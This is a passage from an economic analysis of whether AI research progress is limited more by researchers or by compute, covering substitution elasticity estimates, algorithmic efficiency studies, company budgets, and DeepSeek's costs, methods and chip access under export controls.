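The equation also holds only if companies spend their money where it adds most. One critic doubted that they do, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. On those guesses, a 1% increase in researchers would add about 2.5 times as much output as a 1% increase in compute. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, the company should then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The critic put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that, and suspected that the model was wrong somewhere.

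In his reply, Whitfill offered a better figure for spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7, which reduces the discrepancy to a factor of about 3.6. If the $700 million excludes shares and bonuses, and salary is 40% of compensation, as Whitfill and Wu assumed in their own data, the ratio becomes 1.75 and most of the discrepancy disappears. The comparison is loose because it combines the critic's guesses about Anthropic with OpenAI's spending.

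Whitfill conceded that the equation may misdescribe how companies choose between staff and chips. A company that doubles its staff in a year has to find, train and organise the new people, which adds costs beyond their salaries. A company that buys chips in bulk may get a discount. If these costs or discounts changed over the decade, they would bias the estimate of σ. Whitfill suggested adding earlier staff numbers to the regression as a partial remedy. He also agreed that σ may change as the industry grows.

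Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company does not minimise its costs, its spending still reflects what its managers believe about the value of each input. If researchers are worth so much more than they cost, as the critic guesses, either the managers are mistaken or they can't find enough good people at the going rate. In the second case, researchers are scarcer at the leading American companies than their payrolls suggest.

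### The figure from manufacturing

There is no good estimate for AI research, so one option is to borrow one from an industry that economists have studied for longer. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a value of 0.7 from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated in 2014 how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for the 2021 version of their work, and notes that this range applies to traditional capital, not AI.

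Epoch AI uses the figure cautiously, acknowledging that no good estimate of σ exists for AI research and that it could be 1 or more there. It argues that because complements are common elsewhere in the economy, we should expect them in AI research until someone shows otherwise. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest improvement in efficiency, each at about three to four times a year. This suggests that experiments matter for progress, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence can't show how badly researchers would do without them.

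Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is too low for AI. He considers how fast research could go with unlimited researchers but only today's compute. With γ at 0.5, the limit is about six times the present speed if σ is about 0.7. Across the economic estimates of σ he was given, which run from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, the limit is between two and 100 times. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled help, he finds any limit below ten times implausible and is doubtful about anything below 30 times. He therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

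Some of his reasons come from the difference between a laboratory and a factory. Unlike an AI researcher, the owner of a washing-machine factory cannot learn much by building tiny versions of the product, and can make only modest gains by optimising every step of production. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments every year, as long as it does not keep testing larger models. He also imagines an unlimited number of AI workers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute completely. He does not expect anyone to try this, but the possibility means that a fixed limit cannot hold at the extreme.

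I would not — nobody should — treat these reasons as a measurement.

These are reasons to distrust 0.7, but the range that replaces it comes from intuitions about how fast research could go. The σ that those intuitions imply also depends on γ. If γ is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about spending implies, a σ of 0.83 limits research to about eight times its present speed instead of 32, and a limit of 30 times requires a σ of about 0.89.

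A stronger argument against a low σ for raw compute comes from the history of AI research. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the current boom, while the number of researchers has grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were well below 1, researchers would now be so scarce relative to chips that additional chips would be almost worthless, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on them. That share has grown instead. But the argument fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments, because the number of those has not grown nearly as much. The dispute over the manufacturing figure therefore depends, like the choice between Whitfill and Wu's two regressions, on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

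### What 2026 has added

Newer work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive but offer no new estimate. Tadepalli accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to researchers, but leaves its full role to future research.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a better study, in which AI companies would give their teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute and compare the results. This would remove the problem that companies choose both inputs themselves, but it would be expensive. Using AI systems in place of the additional staff would make it cheaper, though the results would then apply to people only if AI systems work the way people do.

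Ho and Whitfill made a similar proposal in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which was to give individual researchers random compute budgets. They also suggested testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The second test may be more valuable because it would show which of the two regressions is closer to the truth. But testing at the frontier takes as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a handful of companies could do it.

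Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025, but anyone extending the old data to 2026 could not assume the same for the new years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Part of a company's chip budget now buys labour, so counting all of it as experiment compute would mismeasure both compute and labour.

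### From a company to a country

Even a precise σ for companies would need adjusting before being applied to a country, whose σ should be higher than a typical company's. A company that loses access to chips can only change how it works, but in a country, researchers can also move from companies that need enormous experiments to companies that need few. Oberfield and Raval's figure is for a whole sector and allows for such shifts between factories, while Whitfill and Wu's figures do not.

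Export controls cause a different problem, because the regression equation assumes that every company can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. DeepSeek could not legally buy the best American chips in 2023 and 2024, the two years it appears in the data. Its ratio of compute to staff therefore partly reflects what it could get, which a rental price cannot capture. The assumption is more reasonable for the other three companies, but their data show how developers respond when chips become cheaper, whereas China's developers have had to respond to a shortage.

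A country behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders and so run fewer experiments, and Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in company spending. A follower that skips costly exploration should use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion. If followers do save on experiments, a σ estimated mostly from leading companies will overstate how much a chip shortage holds back a country that is catching up.

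The uncertainty about σ matters more for some decisions than for others, as the two invented countries from the discussion of theory show. Country A has 10 units of compute and 1 unit of researchers, country B has 1 unit of compute and 2 units of researchers, and γ is 0.5. In the bottom row of the table, compute stands for near-frontier experiments.

| σ | A doubles researchers | A doubles compute | B doubles researchers | B doubles compute |
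|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | +17% | +78% | +57% | +36% |
| 0.7 (manufacturing) | +62% | +18% | +31% | +45% |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | +100% | 0% | 0% | +100% |

The best choice for each country changes from the first row to the second. But country B gains at least 36% from doubling its compute in every row, whereas doubling its researchers could gain it anywhere from nothing to 57%. For country A, only adding researchers is sure to help. A government that does not know σ therefore takes less risk by adding the input its country is short of, if it can tell which that is.

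## Where efficiency gains come from, and what limits AI companies

Each year, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. People usually credit researchers for this trend, so it is the main reason to think that talent could keep a country near the frontier without many chips. The argument is weaker if researchers need a lot of compute to find better methods, or if the methods work well only in very large models.

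### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold when a model of the same ability takes a tenth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that it has been rising about sixfold a year. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

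*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute. The slope *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, which makes *k* and *b* hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained each generation in four sizes with the same methods and data, so within a generation *b* is constant and only compute can explain differences in capability. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the training compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

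This figure is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*. The gain is about fourfold a year if we use only the LLaMA 2 models, and about 20-fold if we use only LLaMA 3.1. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

On the same scale, the capability of frontier models rose by 0.55 a year. Better methods alone would have raised it by about 0.3, so they account for slightly more than half of the progress and larger training runs for the rest. But we can't credit that half to talent alone. The calculation holds training compute fixed but doesn't account for experiment compute, which also grew enormously. If companies found the better methods by running more experiments, some of the gains from those methods also came from having more compute.

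Efficiency gains also come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure its share. They trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At their largest scale, 10<sup>19</sup> operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. They scored the models on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, which newer text collections may happen to suit. If the result holds for larger models, it is encouraging for a country short of chips, because people can do much of the work of finding and filtering good text without huge experiments.

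The measured rate of progress also depends on the level of ability we choose to track. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, much slower than sixfold a year. The two measures differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that better methods help large models more than small ones.

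### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility directly. A 2024 estimate was that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced this gain.

They began with ablation experiments on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They removed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that most language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the individual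 gains gives 21.7, but the combined gain was smaller because some improvements partly do the same job. Even with estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that activate only some of their parameters, the total came to about 76, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between them grew quickly with size. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. By contrast, a Transformer without the main improvements since 2017 trailed the modern version by about the same factor at every size.

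Suppose the avoidable part of a model's prediction error falls in proportion to *F*<sup>−α</sup> with the old method and *F*<sup>−α′</sup> with the new one. The efficiency gain from switching is then proportional to *F*<sup>1−α/α′</sup>, where *F* is the compute the old method would have used. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α′ is larger, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, the gain increases as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

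They extended these curves to a training run of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and the improvements that work equally well at every scale multiplied it by only 2.6. Together these gains made training about 3,360 times as efficient, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms.

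Much of what looks like a steady flow of good ideas may therefore be the effect of a few ideas and a lot of chips. But this conclusion extrapolates a long way, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to frontier models, which in 2023 had hundreds of billions or more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain when they made the difference in exponents 25% larger or smaller, but they acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. They did no experiments on data and instead assumed that it gave a gain of at most threefold, a quarter of what Patel and Han measured. Their study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, became a major source of progress.

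Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks growth in compute has less effect on recent estimates of efficiency gains. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he guesses that companies compare the compute used to train each new model with what last year's methods would have needed to match it. In an example with made-up numbers, a company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup>, a gain of 3.3. If the company instead tested the new methods at last year's scale of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the gain might be 2.5. Compute has only a year to grow in such a comparison, so its growth inflates the gain only a little, but over a decade, as in the comparison with LSTMs, it inflates the gain a great deal. This is a sensible correction, but it needs real numbers, which Davidson asks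 companies to publish.

### What this means for a country with few chips

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with more compute more than smaller ones. By their figures, the advantage of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year if training runs grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate. This implies that a country whose training runs are a tenth the size of its rival's gets an efficiency gain about 2.2 times smaller from the same invention.

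The factor of 22 overstates the smaller country's disadvantage, because it is measured relative to LSTMs and both countries now use Transformers. Relative to the methods people use today, the smaller country is still behind by a factor of ten. Scale-dependent methods don't add to the disadvantage it already has from its smaller training runs.

They do make it harder for the country to find the next Transformer. A method that works well at large scale may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. In 2020, for example, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data that gave too little weight to data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the study. Within the range that Kaplan's team tested, following the wrong rule did almost no harm, so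 a talented team with only small experiments could easily have missed the mistake. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the rule in 2022 in a study known as Chinchilla, and this is the source of the factor of 3.7.

Once DeepMind had published the correction, however, anyone could use it for free. A country with good researchers and few chips can do well as long as the leaders publish what they learn at scale, or it can work out their methods from their products. It does much worse if the leaders keep their methods secret. The number of chips also matters. DeepSeek, whose efficiency methods are the usual counterexample, had few chips by American standards but still had thousands, enough for experiments far larger than any that Gundlach and colleagues ran.

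### Small training runs, large research budgets

In December 2026 Anthropic released rare evidence from inside a frontier company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that the recent growth in model capabilities came mostly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Yet Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

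These statements are compatible because they are about different uses of compute. The limit of 10<sup>26</sup> applies to training one finished model. The compute that Kaplan considers important also goes into running experiments and producing synthetic data, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology site 机器之心. A company can use enormous amounts of compute to learn how to train a model and then train it with much less. This is consistent with Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute.

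Kaplan's evidence on reinforcement learning supports his first claim. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the initial stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports a similar pattern at OpenAI, where GPT-4o and o3 had nearly identical results in the initial stage but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137. But reinforcement learning also takes compute, so these comparisons don't show how much the models would have improved without extra compute.

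China probably has enough chips for the final training run of a frontier model, if that run takes less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, about 29,000 of them could complete the run in 100 days. RAND estimates that China got more than 30 times that many from illicit production at TSMC alone. A shortage of compute could still explain China's lag, but mostly by limiting the experiments that come before the final run, or because developers need their chips to serve customers.

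This claim calls for some caution. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The discussion also cites Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out the most obvious way it could be misleading. Kaplan was also arguing against an OpenAI proposal to limit models by how well they predict text, so he had a reason to stress progress from other sources. Outsiders have little means of checking the claim. When the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

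### What company budgets reveal

Budgets also provide evidence, because they show how companies choose to divide their money between chips and people. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million for salaries, $1 billion for research compute and about $3 billion for training. If only about a tenth of the combined $4 billion for research compute and training went to final training runs, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, the company spent around $3.6 billion on experiments and other development work, about five times its salary bill.

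If a company minimises its costs, and doubling both compute and staff doubles its research output, then each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. On the narrow definition of research compute, 1% more compute would have raised OpenAI's output by about 0.59%, and 1% more staff by 0.41%. On the wide definition, the figures are 0.84% and 0.16%. Whether compute matters slightly more or much more than staff at the margin therefore depends on whether test runs count as research compute.

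AI companies also pay their employees in shares. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees were receiving an average of about $1.5 million each in shares. That would total about $6 billion, more than eight times the $700 million salary bill for 2024. Many of these employees are not researchers, so the $6 billion can't replace the $700 million, but it is large enough to make any ratio based on salaries alone unreliable.

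Pay for the most sought-after researchers has risen even further. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. At $2 an hour per chip, the same money would rent about 3,600 H100s around the clock for those four years. Meta evidently thought that one researcher could be worth more than that many chips, though he would also have been able to use Meta's other chips.

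Companies' budgets are an unreliable guide to what a country needs. The share spent on each input reflects the value of having a little more of it, which can be very different from the input's total value. A company that spends little on researchers would still produce nothing without them. Budgets also include Nvidia's profit on chips and the extra pay that star researchers get when employers compete for them. When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the United States has no more researchers than before. A country gains only when a researcher arrives from abroad or would otherwise have left, so a bidding war between American companies can make talent look scarcer than it is for the country as a whole.

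A Chinese developer's budget is even weaker evidence, because export controls limit how much of it can go on the best chips.

Better data may become available. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic names three measures that it wants the public to be able to follow, including how it allocates its compute. To allow a comparison of chips with researchers, it would also have to report staff costs.

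### Asking researchers what limits them

Several groups have asked researchers what limits their work. In April 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents tended to put talent ahead of compute, and more of them would have spent extra money on people than on chips. The survey is good evidence about AI research in general, but weaker evidence about frontier development, because most AI researchers do not train frontier models. Someone who studies small models at a university can run short of students long before running short of chips. The researchers who used the most compute were also more worried about getting enough of it. A national research budget and a strategy for reaching the frontier could therefore reasonably have different priorities.

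In 2024, Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about how automation might change their work. They said writing and debugging code was a large part of the job, and they expected AI to take over much of that work first. Time was an important limit for these researchers, and more engineers or better coding tools would have eased it.

By 2026, AI systems had largely removed that limit at Anthropic. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, quotes some of the employees METR interviewed. One described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Another said that people could try ten ideas at once and see which worked. The quotations are second-hand and come from only a few employees of one company, but they fit what the economic theory predicts for complements.

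Compute may have been a less visible limit at Anthropic because the company kept adding more of it. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their extra ideas. He assumes that progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup>*K*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is research compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

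Tadepalli's weak point is that he infers the growth in compute from what a sensible company would do. If chips become much more expensive as a company buys more of them, Anthropic would have added fewer, and more of the credit would go to AI. His exponents are also doubtful, because a company following his formula would spend 45% of its research budget on compute, less than either estimate for OpenAI. A larger exponent for compute would strengthen his conclusion.

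According to Barlark, METR expected no significant bottleneck in Anthropic's experiment compute over the next twelve months, and Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to get more compute when it needs it. Compute can be essential to a company's research without anyone there feeling short of it, as long as the company can keep buying chips. A developer under export controls may have equally good researchers and the same need for experiments, but it can't keep buying chips in the same way.

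## Companies that had much of one input and little of the other

Some AI companies have had huge numbers of chips but a new team, while others have had a strong team but few chips. The best-known company short of chips is DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and nearly matched OpenAI's o1. Investors had expected AI to need ever more chips, and when they suddenly doubted this, American technology stocks lost $1 trillion in value, according to Gul.

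### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general-purpose model that it had released a month earlier. Its staff published the chip-hours for both models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, initial training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
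| V3, later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, the prototype of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

V3's initial training took less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. R1-Zero and R1 needed only 512 of these chips for about 12 days. The $294,000 sometimes quoted as the cost of R1 covers only the R1 stages, not the training of V3, which DeepSeek had to pay for first.

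The chip-hours are believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To finish in the stated time, each chip had to run at about 35% of its top speed at ordinary precision, which is normal for a large training run.

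The dollar figure is much less informative. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, note that experts widely dispute the claim that V3 cost only $6 million. DeepSeek's staff based the figure on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and state that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and hardware purchases. At about $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost around $60 million, ten times the stated training cost, though DeepSeek could reuse them for other models.

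Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the experiments cost, but the computation used in one of them can be estimated. To test a single design decision, whether to train with less precise numbers, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters on 0.9 trillion tokens twice, once in the old number format and once in the new one. If that model had as many active parameters as DeepSeek's earlier V2, which it resembled, the two runs together took about 7% as much computation as V3's initial training. If final training took the same share of development compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, V3's development used between $25 million and $58 million of compute.

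DeepSeek also had a sizeable team. The V3 report names 199 people, about 150 of them in research and engineering, and the R1 report lists 18 core contributors and 177 others. At an illustrative $200,000 each, the 150 researchers and engineers would cost $30 million a year. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, 265 people signed the system card for OpenAI's o1, a document about the model's abilities and risks. By this rough count, DeepSeek's team was about three-quarters the size of OpenAI's.

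The two teams differed more in their mix of people. OpenAI's authors averaged 4,403 citations each, but their median was only 338, so a few highly cited researchers raised the average. DeepSeek's core authors had a lower average, 1,554, and a higher median, 501. Citations are a poor measure of skill in training large models, especially for young researchers, but these figures are not evidence that DeepSeek was short of talent.

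### How DeepSeek's methods save computation

V3 is a mixture of experts, a model made up of many small networks, only a few of which process each token. A router scores 256 of these "experts" for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores, and another expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion in memory.

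The experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them. The H800's links are slow, and without countermeasures the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers made up for this weakness in the hardware by writing software that does both at once and by sending each token to at most four of the eight-chip machines in the cluster.

Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, needs a lot of memory. A conventional model stores several long lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has read. V3 stores one much shorter list and reconstructs the keys and values from it when it needs them. This takes some extra arithmetic but shrinks the stored data by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The smaller storage mainly helps when running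 the finished model, because one chip can then serve many more users.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. These numbers cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can spoil the accuracy of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of values its own scale, added up partial results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in longer formats. In the tests described above, the error that the model minimises in training changed by less than 0.25%. The engineers also needed chips to run the experiment that showed a simpler version of the method failed badly on a model with 16 billion parameters.

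For R1, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were right. If *r* is the reward for one answer, the method scores it as

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the 16) / (their standard deviation)

Training then makes answers with a high *A* more likely. The usual method also trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. DeepSeek avoided using compute on a second model, but still needed it for trial and error. R1-Zero wrote more than five million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

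### Can a skilled team replace chips?

A comparison of DeepSeek with Meta is the best evidence that skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 30.8 million hours to train on H100s. DeepSeek had a fraction of Meta's chips and trained V3 in 2.8 million hours, an eleventh as many, on H800s, which calculate equally fast. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than Llama 3.1 on most tests.

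Nearly all of the difference comes from DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta's engineers knew about mixtures of experts but chose the simpler design because it was easier to train reliably. DeepSeek did not have enough chips to do the same. It made the harder design work at this scale, which took both skill and a few thousand chips.

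Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has stressed the importance of people. In July 2024 he told the journalist Lily Yu that Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people more than they lacked capital for innovation. He described his team as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students. DeepSeek's method of compressing attention memory began as one young researcher's idea, though a team then spent months getting it to work.

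In the same interview, however, Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. He also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computation as the world's best to get the same result, because their model designs and their use of data were each about half as efficient. If he was right, Chinese researchers in mid-2024 were not yet making up for the shortage of chips, and their less efficient methods were making it worse.

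DeepSeek also had a lot of chips for a start-up. Yu describes it as the only company in China outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. High-Flyer built this reserve before the export controls began, and Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis guessed in 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, though he had no access to its accounts. RAND adds that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than any single training run. A company with enough chips could therefore produce an excellent model even if its country had a serious shortage.

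Another reply is that DeepSeek was following work others had already done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what the normal fall in costs would predict. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months earlier. If costs fall about fourfold a year, a similar model should have cost under $10 million by the time of V3, and V3 was still somewhat weaker than Sonnet in his view. Amodei favours export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but his arithmetic is sound. It suggests that DeepSeek was an efficient follower, but not that it could have reached the same point first. R1 also came four months after OpenAI had previewed o1 and shown that long reasoning was worthwhile.

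### Distillation as a rival explanation

DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' chips by training on their models' outputs. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of this in September, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said extraction was not the only explanation for China's progress.

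DeepSeek's own experiments show how much a follower can gain by learning from a stronger model. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model by trial and error, using reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. When they instead trained the same model on examples generated with the help of R1, it scored 72.6%, and the training took less compute.

It is harder to establish whether DeepSeek did this with American models. Its staff say they did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's initial training, but they found that the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero then learned to reason without worked examples, using only checks of its final answers. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not copy it directly. And distillation does not explain the faster communication software or the compressed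 attention memory, because a model's outputs do not reveal how its developer built it.

Later models may owe more to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 150,000 suspicious exchanges with its models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's total is small compared with the roughly 800,000 examples it used in one stage of R1's training, but even a few well-chosen examples can be valuable.

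American companies' crackdown on distillation has coincided with tighter chip controls, so if Chinese models fell further behind, that would not show which of the two was responsible. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists both among the pressures on Chinese developers and gives a possible lag of up to nine months.

### What Liang reportedly told investors

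In May 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, about $7.4 billion, and its founder, Liang, spoke to investors. Minutes of the meeting leaked in July. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang said all the differences in talent, models and applications between China and the United States came down to computing power. DeepSeek thought it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

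DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, and Bloomberg could not verify it. But Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. That makes it more likely that the minutes reflect a real meeting, though some of the numbers in them may still be wrong.

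By the rough calibration from the discussion of theory, a developer with equally good methods and a twentieth of the training compute would be about 14 months behind. That is within the range of 12 to 18 months, so on these figures compute could explain the whole lag.

Reports differ on the lag. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the frontier, and Ahmed's upper figure for Chinese models is nine months. Under the same calibration, we would expect an eight-month lag from a developer with between a fifth and a sixth of the leader's compute. If DeepSeek has a twentieth, good methods, distillation or borrowed ideas must be making up for a factor of about 3.5 in compute.

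The figure of one twentieth is hard to interpret. Zhang reports that DeepSeek had compute equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Twenty times that is 400,000, but a single campus that Oracle is building for OpenAI in Texas will hold the equivalent of over 700,000 H100s. Liang may have been comparing the compute used to train particular models, or referring to an earlier date. The late deliveries also cast doubt on Patel's guess that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips in 2024. The 10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek has acknowledged are equivalent to only about 5,000 H100s, which fits the minutes much better.

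Liang reportedly said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one even if it spent all its new money on computing power. But at $2 an hour per chip, training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $130 million, less than 2% of the sum he had raised. His statement makes sense only if he included the cost of the chips, experiments, data and reinforcement learning needed to get that far, or if DeepSeek cannot get enough chips at close to the normal price.

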